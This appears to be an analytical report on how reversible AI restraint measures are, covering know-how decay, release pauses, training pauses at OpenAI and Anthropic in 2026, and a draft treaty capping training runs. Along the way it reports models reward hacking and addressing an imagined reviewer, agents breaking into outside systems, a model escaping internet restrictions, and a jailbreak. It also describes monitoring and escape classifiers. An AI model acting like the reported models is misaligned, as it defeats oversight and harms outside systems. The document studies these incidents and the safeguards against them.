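Nobody appears to have published a rate at which an AI laboratory loses know-how, so any estimate has to start from the conditions under which other industries lose it. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented such losses in aircraft production, shipbuilding and service franchises, which are all labor-intensive, have high turnover and depend on what individual workers learn. He contrasts them with chemical plants and chip factories, where learning comes mostly from engineers who keep adjusting the process. Training a large model looks more like the second group, because a few hundred specialists tune a process that runs on extremely expensive equipment and store the results as code and settings. This is a reason to expect slower decay than at Lockheed, at least for the part of the process that the code captures.

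Staff departures are the best-evidenced of the possible ways to lose know-how, although the evidence comes from outside AI. Brachet and David studied ambulance companies and separated the effect of people leaving from the effect of individual skills fading. Both were sizable, and turnover had twice the effect of skill decay. If the same held at an AI laboratory, the number of engineers who left would matter more than how much skill the rest had lost. A laboratory that moves people to other projects during a halt, as Anthropic did in 2026, at least keeps them available to return.

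The history of AI companies also shows that know-how moves with people when they change employers. A group of researchers left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic released a competitive model about two years later. OpenAI finished GPT-4 without them. A laboratory that keeps working can evidently lose a strong group without being crippled, because the people who stay can teach others during the next training run. A halt removes that opportunity. Congress worried that the weapons laboratories would lose experienced people while having no new work on which to train their replacements, and no AI company has yet been through years of that.

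**Know-how specific to very large runs.** A laboratory may do thousands of small training runs a year but only a handful at full scale, and some faults appear only at full scale. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of the Olympic Games, gathers reasons organizations learn less from projects that are far apart in time. Teams break up, memory fades, and information gets lost at handovers, such as the one from a project's planners to the people who carry it out. The Olympics are an extreme case because each host city is largely new to the job, whereas a laboratory normally keeps much of its team from one run to the next.

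The L-1011 gives a rough idea of how much experience carries over between similar tasks. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, built in the same plants. Benkard estimated that experience with the older version counted for only about 70 percent toward the new one, so the first of the new planes took about 25 percent more labor. A laboratory that resumed at a larger scale or on new chips would suffer this loss as well as forgetting. With Benkard's figures, a year's halt followed by a switch to a variant would leave the effective stock of experience at 0.61 × 0.70, or 43 percent, and productivity at 59 percent of its old level. These figures are specific to aircraft, but the two losses should multiply in the same way in other fields.

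Published accounts of training runs confirm that scale brings its own problems, and suggest that engineers can turn some of the know-how into software. Meta released the logbook of a run of about two months in 2022, in which hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. In a much larger run two years later, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Only three needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest. Engineers who returned after a long halt would inherit that software, but they would still need to understand it well enough to repair it when new equipment failed in new ways.

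The timing of a halt probably matters too. Lockheed twice moved production of a naval patrol aircraft, the P-3, to a different plant. According to Benkard, the move in the middle of a production run was a disaster, while the move between runs did little harm. An AI laboratory that stops between training runs has time to write up what it learned from the last one, but if it stops halfway through a run, its engineers take their half-finished diagnoses with them when they leave.

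AI systems that help with research can log every command, setting and failed experiment, which few engineers have the patience to do. A new employee could then ask such a system why the team abandoned a particular approach. Engineers may retire or join a competitor, but a developer can keep the system by storing its weights in a file. These are plausible reasons to expect know-how to decay more slowly, but there is hardly any evidence that it would. Staff would also lose this help if the restraint measure barred them from using the most capable models.

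The nearest thing to a test is a simulation, *Frontier Autolab* (2026), in which language models ran imaginary firms through fifty years of technological change. Apart from the state of the company, each firm's only memory was a written playbook. One firm accumulated about forty lessons, mostly about technologies and markets, and revised them when events proved them wrong. Another wrote down fifteen lessons, all about how to test a business idea, and none of them named a technology. The firms with lessons about markets reinvented themselves at every transition, while the firm with lessons about procedure kept its name for six eras and changed its business only three times. So the contents of a written memory depend heavily on what its writer thought worth keeping, even in a setting with no machinery or physical craft to record.

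Complete logs would avoid that kind of selection, but they would not show which of the many recorded details the result depended on, which is the problem the Fogbank engineers faced. Owning the equipment is not always enough either. Kingcnut describes how Moses Brown, an early American textile maker, bought a spinning machine of the English type. Neither he nor his workers could run it properly until Samuel Slater, who had operated such machines in England, arrived and repaired it.

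The obvious remedy is regular practice. The Ise shrine in Japan, which kingcnut also mentions, is rebuilt every twenty years, partly so that each generation of carpenters learns from the one before. On a smaller scale, a laboratory could have employees who missed the last large training run rebuild part of it from the records, and count how often they had to ask someone who was there. Repeating the exercise every few months during a halt would give the first direct measurement of how fast this know-how fades. It would need some computing time, which the restraint measure would have to permit.

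## Pausing releases: Claude Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

A release pause puts little of a laboratory's know-how at risk, because its engineers keep training and running models. To release a finished model, the company has to assign chips to it, switch on the safeguards and open access to customers, which should take days if everything is ready. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos models from the public for months, the US government made it withdraw two models it had just launched, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Each pause was technically quick to reverse, but the companies could not always decide when to reverse it, and they had no control over what competitors did in the meantime.

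### The Mythos delay

Claude Mythos is a family of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic began using an early version internally on February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic published the card on April 7, the first time it had published one without making the model generally available. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a program of more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Anthropic released its first widely available model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

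*Behold Mythos!* explains that Anthropic launched two versions in June. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block answers in some high-risk areas. By then, Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April, was already out of date.

The length of the restraint is harder to establish. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, reports that Anthropic had planned the release for February. But Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying only that the company first had the models then. A laboratory normally needs some weeks to turn an early version into a product. Since Anthropic's earlier system cards had accompanied models on general sale, April 7 is a reasonable guess at when Mythos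 would otherwise have launched. The pause delayed public access by nine weeks if counted from that date, or by fifteen if counted from February 24.

On October 21, Amodei wrote of the delay in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was defending his company's safety record, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice look large.

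His claim is still plausible. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* is an estimate of the jump to Mythos Preview. If that is right, and rivals kept to the earlier trend, Anthropic had a lead of about six months. A nine-week hold would have left it about four months to sell something its competitors couldn't match, and a fifteen-week hold about two and a half.

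Anthropic's lead was probably shorter in computer security than elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on the market before Fable 5, and skeptics cited by Epoch AI argue that it equaled Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. Anthropic was still ahead on broader measures in June, when its new models topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests.

Another explanation for the delay is that Anthropic also lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice its later price for Claude Opus 5, and warned subscribers that they might have to pay for extra usage after June 23. A shortage of chips might well lead a company to ration a model this way, but a company might also charge more simply because it has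 the best product on the market. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic into several of the decisions Amodei listed (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), though he was commenting on the whole list and not specifically on Mythos.

Both explanations could be true. A shortage of chips would explain why few customers got access, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose companies working on cyber defense over those willing to pay the most. If capacity was a limit, though, the delay cost Anthropic less than Amodei suggests, because the company could not have sold much more. The shortage would also have made the pause harder to lift, because Anthropic would have needed more chips from its suppliers or would have had to take them from models that were already earning money.

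### The order against Fable 5

The US government stopped the release of Fable 5 three days after it began. According to San Marino RTV's *Pressioni governo Usa su Anthropic*, the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether or not they were in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

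In a letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed the models under export controls covering all locations abroad and all foreigners in the United States, according to an Axios report cited in SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*. American export law has long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export, so the controls could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* adds that Lutnick acted with input from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers these controls.

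Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which someone asked Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It called the order a probable misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. The business newsletter Stratechery, in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, accepted that Anthropic's cautious rollout had been justified, but pointed out that people can jailbreak the guardrails of a publicly released model.

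Anthropic needed the administration's agreement to bring the models back, and the administration changed its conditions. At first an official told Axios that Fable 5 would stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security apparatus, which could take a few weeks and which Anthropic could do nothing to speed up. Within a week the administration was asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak instead. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought this was impossible, because a model that can write secure code must also be able to recognize insecure code. On the seventh day of the suspension he put the chance that it would end by July 1 at slightly under 50%.

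The pause ended after about 18 days. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which reports on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, confirms that the government lifted the restrictions and that Anthropic redeployed both models. If Anthropic had to change its safeguards to get the restrictions lifted, that work counts toward the cost to restore.

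The time needed to restore the models depends on whose decision it is measured from. Anthropic wanted them back from the first evening, so it waited about 18 days, and no one could have given an upper limit at the time. The government could end the suspension at any time, so measured from its decision, restoration took only as long as Anthropic needed to switch the models back on. The administration had earlier asked Anthropic, without success, to hold back the release. If Anthropic had agreed, the public would have gone without the same models, but the company would have kept, at least formally, the power to end the pause.

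Customers lost access to Anthropic's most capable models, though its other models kept working. After three days, most customers probably did not yet depend on Fable 5. A hospital or bank that had built its software around a model for a year would have much more to rewrite and retest if the model were suddenly withdrawn, so the government's speed limited the damage in that respect. Anthropic nevertheless told investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow, and that they could harm its reputation with customers, partners and employees whatever the outcome. A buyer who has seen a supplier lose a product overnight may sensibly keep a second supplier, even after the product returns.

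### GPT-6.1 Astra and the aging of a shelved model

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. KTVU's chronology of the year's incidents, published two months later, lists the halt but no subsequent release. Anthropic's published comparisons of November 9 still used the older GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's entry, which suggests that the newer model was not yet on the market.

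The main danger with Anthropic's Mythos was misuse. A developer can reduce that danger without changing the model by adding classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. OpenAI was instead worried that GPT-6.1 Astra itself might act without permission. To fix that, a developer may have to train the model further, or confine it more tightly and make it less useful. OpenAI could still release the existing model within days of deciding to, but if it retrains the model until it is satisfied, customers will get a different one, perhaps under another name.

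A model's weights do not deteriorate during a pause, but the price its developer can charge for it falls. On September 22, six days before the halt, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol, which it said matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at coding, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. Sol cost $2 per million input tokens, about a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which was 20 percent cheaper than its predecessor and up to 30 percent faster. It scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of software development, compared with 42.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*.

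These figures, which come from the companies themselves, show how quickly competitors advance, but not how GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. A model that would have led the market in October may be ordinary by spring, and its owner would then have to decide whether running it was still worth the chips.

A developer can get some value from a shelved model without selling it, by using it to write code and run experiments, training cheaper models on its outputs, or starting the next round of training from its weights. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company meant to use only internally, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A release pause also hardly affects tacit capacity, because the engineers who built the model can still work with it every day, unless the safety concern is serious enough to keep it from them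 too.

### Anthropic's release hold of November 2026

Anthropic's latest pause also affected internal use. On November 30, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these delays costly but did not say how much money they had cost or which launches had slipped.

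Anthropic's release hold has no end date. It lasts until the classifiers are good enough, and Anthropic decides when they are. A separate six-week delay applies to pretraining the next model and leaves the models already on sale available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage on releases but applies the six weeks to the release, which makes the hold look more definite than it is. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, distinguishes the two delays.

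Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the hold applies only to some newer models and that the products that mattered for sales had arrived on schedule. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay. The objection is fair with regard to holding cost, since a company that has just launched its best model loses little by briefly delaying the next one. The cost would rise if the classifiers weren't ready until summer and a competitor launched something better in the meantime.

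### Customers and lead

The table profiles each pause, with the laboratory as the actor. The entries are judgments based on the cases above, and the times assume that the laboratory has already decided to release the model as it is.

| Pause | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Who can stand in the way | Tacit capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | Days; longer if chips were short | Mostly staff time | Chip suppliers, if capacity was short | Nearly all |
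| Fable 5, June | About 18 days; no upper limit in a bad case | Staff time, plus any changes the government required | The US government, which can refuse | Nearly all |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from September | Days; months for a retrained version | Mostly staff time; a retrained version costs more | The US government, if it uses export controls again | Nearly all |
| Anthropic's hold, November | Days | Mostly staff time | The US government, if it uses export controls again | Nearly all, unless limits on internal use last |

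The table leaves out holding costs, such as the work on safeguards that Anthropic did during the Mythos delay.

The short times in the table are for absolute restoration, meaning the model is back on sale. The company is less certain to regain its position against its rivals. Customers can switch to a competing model with little effort during a pause, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to both Anthropic's models and competing ones through their cloud services. Switching back is just as easy, but customers have less reason to do it if the competing model works well enough and their staff have already adapted their software to it. Even if they return, the company does not recover the sales it lost during the weeks of the pause.

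The commercial damage to Anthropic was evidently bearable. UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which relays a CNBC report, puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, about 1,200 percent more than a year earlier. That period includes the whole Mythos delay and the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic might have earned more without them, but it was growing so fast that any loss does not show in the total. A laboratory with flat sales and one main product could not count on the same outcome.

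Pausing a release may hurt a developer's lead less than its sales if ChinaTalk is right that competitors slow down when they have no new outputs to train on. According to iXBT, Amodei does not consider such copying a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, and worries more that a copy would inherit a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If he is right about the commercial threat, holding a model back slows competitors less than ChinaTalk suggests.

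### Withheld models and published weights

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on their own machine, pass it on and train it to ignore its safeguards. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies other people hold. OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for almost nine months in 2019. It could have ended that pause at any time, but nobody could undo the release after it published the weights in November.

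Fable 5 was in between. Customers used it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so Anthropic could switch it off worldwide on the evening the order came. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the order would have come three days too late. Even so, withdrawing a model does not completely undo its release. Users keep the programs and answers they obtained, and an attacker who found a flaw with the model's help still knows about it.

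The difference affects how long a developer should wait before each step. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance a model is dangerous, and that another month of testing would reveal the danger half the time. Let *B* be the value of releasing the model a month earlier, and *H* the harm a dangerous model would do over ten years if nobody stopped it. Waiting a month before publishing the weights is worthwhile if 0.05 × 0.5 × *H* is greater than *B*, which means *H* must be more than 40 times *B*.

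If the developer instead offers the model through its own servers, it can run the same tests after launch and withdraw the model if they reveal a danger. Waiting then prevents only the first month's harm, which is *H*/120 if the harm is spread evenly over the ten years. *H* would have to be more than 4,800 times *B* to justify the wait. Much of the harm from a model like Mythos might come early, before software owners could fix the flaws in their products. That would bring the two thresholds closer together and strengthen the case for Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start.

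A developer only keeps this choice while its copy of the weights is secure. Anyone who steals a withheld model can publish it, and the developer can't recall a stolen copy any more than one it released itself. The choice also matters less if other developers release similar models. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had its own models. Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos, but people it turned away could use GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at the thing Anthropic had been worried about.

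## Pausing training runs: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

A paused training run, unlike a withheld model, is unfinished and still needs its chips, software and training tasks to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training in 2026 and resumed most of it within weeks. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next large run. Both companies say they spent the time meeting new safety conditions, which they had set themselves and could have relaxed. Neither company reports technical difficulty in restarting a run.

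### How a paused run resumes

Engineers resume a paused run by loading a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, they also reconnect the environments, which are the software setups that hold the tasks, the grader and the tools the model may use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February, when Mythos Preview was in training. Staff saw that the model had begun to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly and was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They went back to a checkpoint from before the model had picked up these habits, and they changed the environments. Apart from the repairs, Anthropic lost three days of computation.

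Environments can take longer to restore than weights. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the underlying software. It found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments and readmitted those only after they were fixed and reviewers had recertified them. The freeze did not cover training itself, but its length gives a rough idea of how long a full review takes.

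### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then examined each job on the clusters separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

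OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on August 18, apparently after it had ended. OpenAI did not give exact dates, but an Associated Press report in Arab News puts the start in July.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. In the meantime it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, to see how they behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But many jobs involving Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. Research on safety and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) went first. Mia Glaese, who leads that research at OpenAI,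 said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", the news site Forkast reported.

OpenAI's summer pause ended at different times for different runs. It ended after two weeks for one group of models. The largest run restarted on August 28, after OpenAI put its new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

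In August OpenAI called the large run "planned", but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. If it had, engineers could have continued from a checkpoint; otherwise there was nothing to restore, and the run started late, on August 28.

### The September pause

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training got past the company's internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours, because an automatic shutdown that staff were counting on did not happen. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable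 models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to resume training the model involved.

Exame and IANS, which both draw on OpenAI's own incident report, date the incident to September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, dates it to September 2, probably because it dropped the zero. The later date is almost certainly right, because OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable that it resumed on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began.

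The Associated Press gave a third version, in which OpenAI decided to halt on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. The public learned of the pause that day, but OpenAI said it had begun five days earlier. The company may have stopped the affected run first and the rest of its training later in the week.

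Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software the company used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. It then resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on the same day. It judged for itself that the protections were sufficient, and conceded that future models might find other gaps. It had already told the Associated Press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

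### Anthropic's paused environments and delayed pretraining

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After finding that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, engineers built a classifier to detect attempts to escape an environment, and took care that training would not reward models for evading the classifier. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others were awaiting an improved classifier.

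A developer can therefore switch off some of a training run's tasks and continue with the rest, which makes this kind of pause easy to lift in stages. But the model gets less practice at the tasks that were switched off, so the resumed run differs slightly from the one the developer had planned.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, called this pause plausibly much more expensive than Anthropic's simultaneous halt to cybersecurity tests. It also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had come close to the broad, lasting stop that campaigners want. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around this time, but the commentary assumed the model had finished training well before the pause.

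In the spring, months before these incidents, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

By late October Anthropic had also decided to postpone the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, Amodei said on November 30 that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects, and to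 set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. By the end of November Anthropic had also put its separate hold on releases in place.

### Restart time and safety conditions

The published lengths of these pauses are longer than the restoration times. Restoration time starts when a company decides to lift a measure, and here the company made that decision only after it had finished its tests and repairs. OpenAI's 11 days in September consisted of finding flaws, fixing them, deciding to resume and restarting. The company hasn't said how long the restart took, but it must have been less than 11 days and was probably a small part of them.

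Both companies set their own conditions for resuming. If a competitor had launched a much better model on September 24, OpenAI could have decided that afternoon that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had no such option in June, when the government made it withdraw Fable 5. A condition that the company judges for itself can also prolong a pause, because engineers who look for flaws tend to find more. Outsiders therefore can't predict the length of such a pause from the technology alone.

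A safety condition can also add work to a restart. In the summer OpenAI removed shared services it considered vulnerable and cut back standing access rights across its research systems. Jobs that relied on the old setup could not run until engineers adapted them. Even if OpenAI had waived its new standard, it would still have had to rebuild what it had removed. Moving those jobs to new environments therefore counts as part of the restoration, which took weeks.

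Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model of its own for research meant to make later models more capable, with exceptions for safety and security work. The wait ends on a known date, so nobody has to judge when to lift it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps to the 14 days.

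### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Most of the cost appears to come from the safeguards rather than from pausing runs, since the company would have paid for stronger isolation and more monitoring even without stopping any runs.

The only figure OpenAI published is its estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computation used to run models rather than adjust their weights. The percentage varies a good deal between jobs. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity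 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before the grader can score it. Suppose that inference accounts for 60 percent of a run's computation and that OpenAI monitors all of it. Monitoring would add 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, to the total, so a run that took 100 days would take 112 on the same chips.

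Whether OpenAI has fully restored its training then depends on the measure. Every chip may be in use again, but together they complete only about 89 percent as much training per day as before. To return to the old pace, OpenAI would need 12 percent more computing power for as long as it keeps the monitoring. That extra computing power is a running cost of the monitoring and doesn't belong under cost to restore.

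Experts told Fortune that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI would have needed this investigation with or without a pause. The holding cost, mainly idle chips and delayed research, is unknown for both companies. It was presumably lower than the size of the clusters suggests, because developers can use chips from a paused run for other work.

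The remaining cost to restore is small. It includes the time engineers spend restarting runs and adapting jobs to new environments, plus any training the developer has to repeat. The only published example of repeated training is from February, when Anthropic discarded three days of training because the model had learned something bad. A developer that stops a healthy run just after saving a checkpoint loses almost nothing.

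### Can outsiders confirm Anthropic's delay?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the pretraining delay happened. Outsiders never saw a schedule with a November start and will not see when the run begins in January. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. A company whose data or chips weren't ready until January could describe an ordinary postponement as restraint, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

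The best reply comes from Tech Trenches itself. In its share prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something. The prospectus also predates Amodei's essay by five weeks, so he did not invent the delay for the essay.

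The legal risk of misleading shareholders makes some parts of the claim more credible than others. "Recently" and "more than a month" are loose enough that a shareholder would find it hard to prove either false. It would be even harder to prove that safety was not the real reason, since a company can have several reasons for a delay and mention the most flattering one. The prospectus makes it likely that a delay occurred, but provides little evidence of how long the delay would have been without the safety work.

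The share price also doesn't show whether investors thought the delay was costly. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, so index funds had to buy it regardless of the delay.

An evaluator inside the company could settle the matter with fairly little effort. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent from August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Someone with similar access could record a run's planned start date, then later confirm when it began and how the chips were used in between.

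If outsiders can't observe a pause, a company can end it without their knowledge. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For three weeks, any competitor that had slowed down in response would have been matching a pause that had already ended. Secrecy makes a restraint measure easier for a company to reverse, but it gives rivals less reason to join.

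### Is six weeks substantial?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese laboratories seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If rivals keep working at full speed and the delay sets Anthropic back by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. It would lose 23 percent of a six-month lead over a Chinese laboratory, or 12 percent of a twelve-month lead.

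METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace, which makes the sacrifice look larger. But competitors may have sped up too, in which case the lead in months is still the better measure.

The assumption that Anthropic loses the full six weeks is more doubtful. Pretraining is only one stage of the work, and the company can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models, conduct small experiments and prepare for the run itself. If the extra preparation prevents a failure halfway through, Anthropic will recover some of the time. However, moving researchers to safety projects increases the loss because it slows those other activities too.

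Amodei's claim is therefore reasonable when applied to Anthropic's competition with OpenAI or Google, where six weeks can decide who has the best model on the market. The delay is modest in its competition with Chinese laboratories. If Anthropic does start in January, six weeks is closer to the most it could lose than to what it will probably lose.

### The profile, and how far it applies

The table profiles each pause, with the company as the actor. The restart times are estimates because neither company has published them.

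| Pause | Length | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third parties that can refuse | Tacit capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks for some models, longer for others | Days; weeks for jobs that needed new environments | Staff time, including work on those jobs | None known | Nearly all |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Probably a few days at most | Mostly staff time; the abandoned run, if OpenAI replaces it | None known | Nearly all |
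| Anthropic's environments, summer | Several weeks, longer for some | Days after approval | Mostly staff time | None known | Nearly all |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November | At least six weeks | Days; longer if the chips are busy with other work | Mostly staff time | None known | Nearly all |

Neither company appears to have needed anyone's permission to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but on October 22, three weeks after training resumed, they said they had not verified the fixes. If a law had required their approval, the table would list them as third parties that could refuse permission.

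The know-how entries are high because the teams stayed together and kept working. A team that stopped completely for six weeks would lose only about 6 percent of its accumulated experience, even at the rate of forgetting estimated for Lockheed's aircraft factory, and neither company stopped completely.

Pauses of weeks are weak evidence about how reversible a pause of years would be. In 2026 the engineers were still on the payroll and the half-trained models were still worth finishing. After three years, a developer might still have the checkpoint, but the model would probably be so far behind that nobody would want to finish it. The cost to restore would then include a whole new training run.

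## Capping training runs by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic could each end their 2026 pauses whenever they chose. A government that signs an international cap on the size of training runs gives up much of that freedom, because other governments have a say in when the cap rises. No such cap appears to be in force, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts to negotiate one as in very early stages. Evidence on how easily states could lift a cap therefore comes from draft texts, older treaties and mathematical models.

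### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which other powers could join later.

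The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

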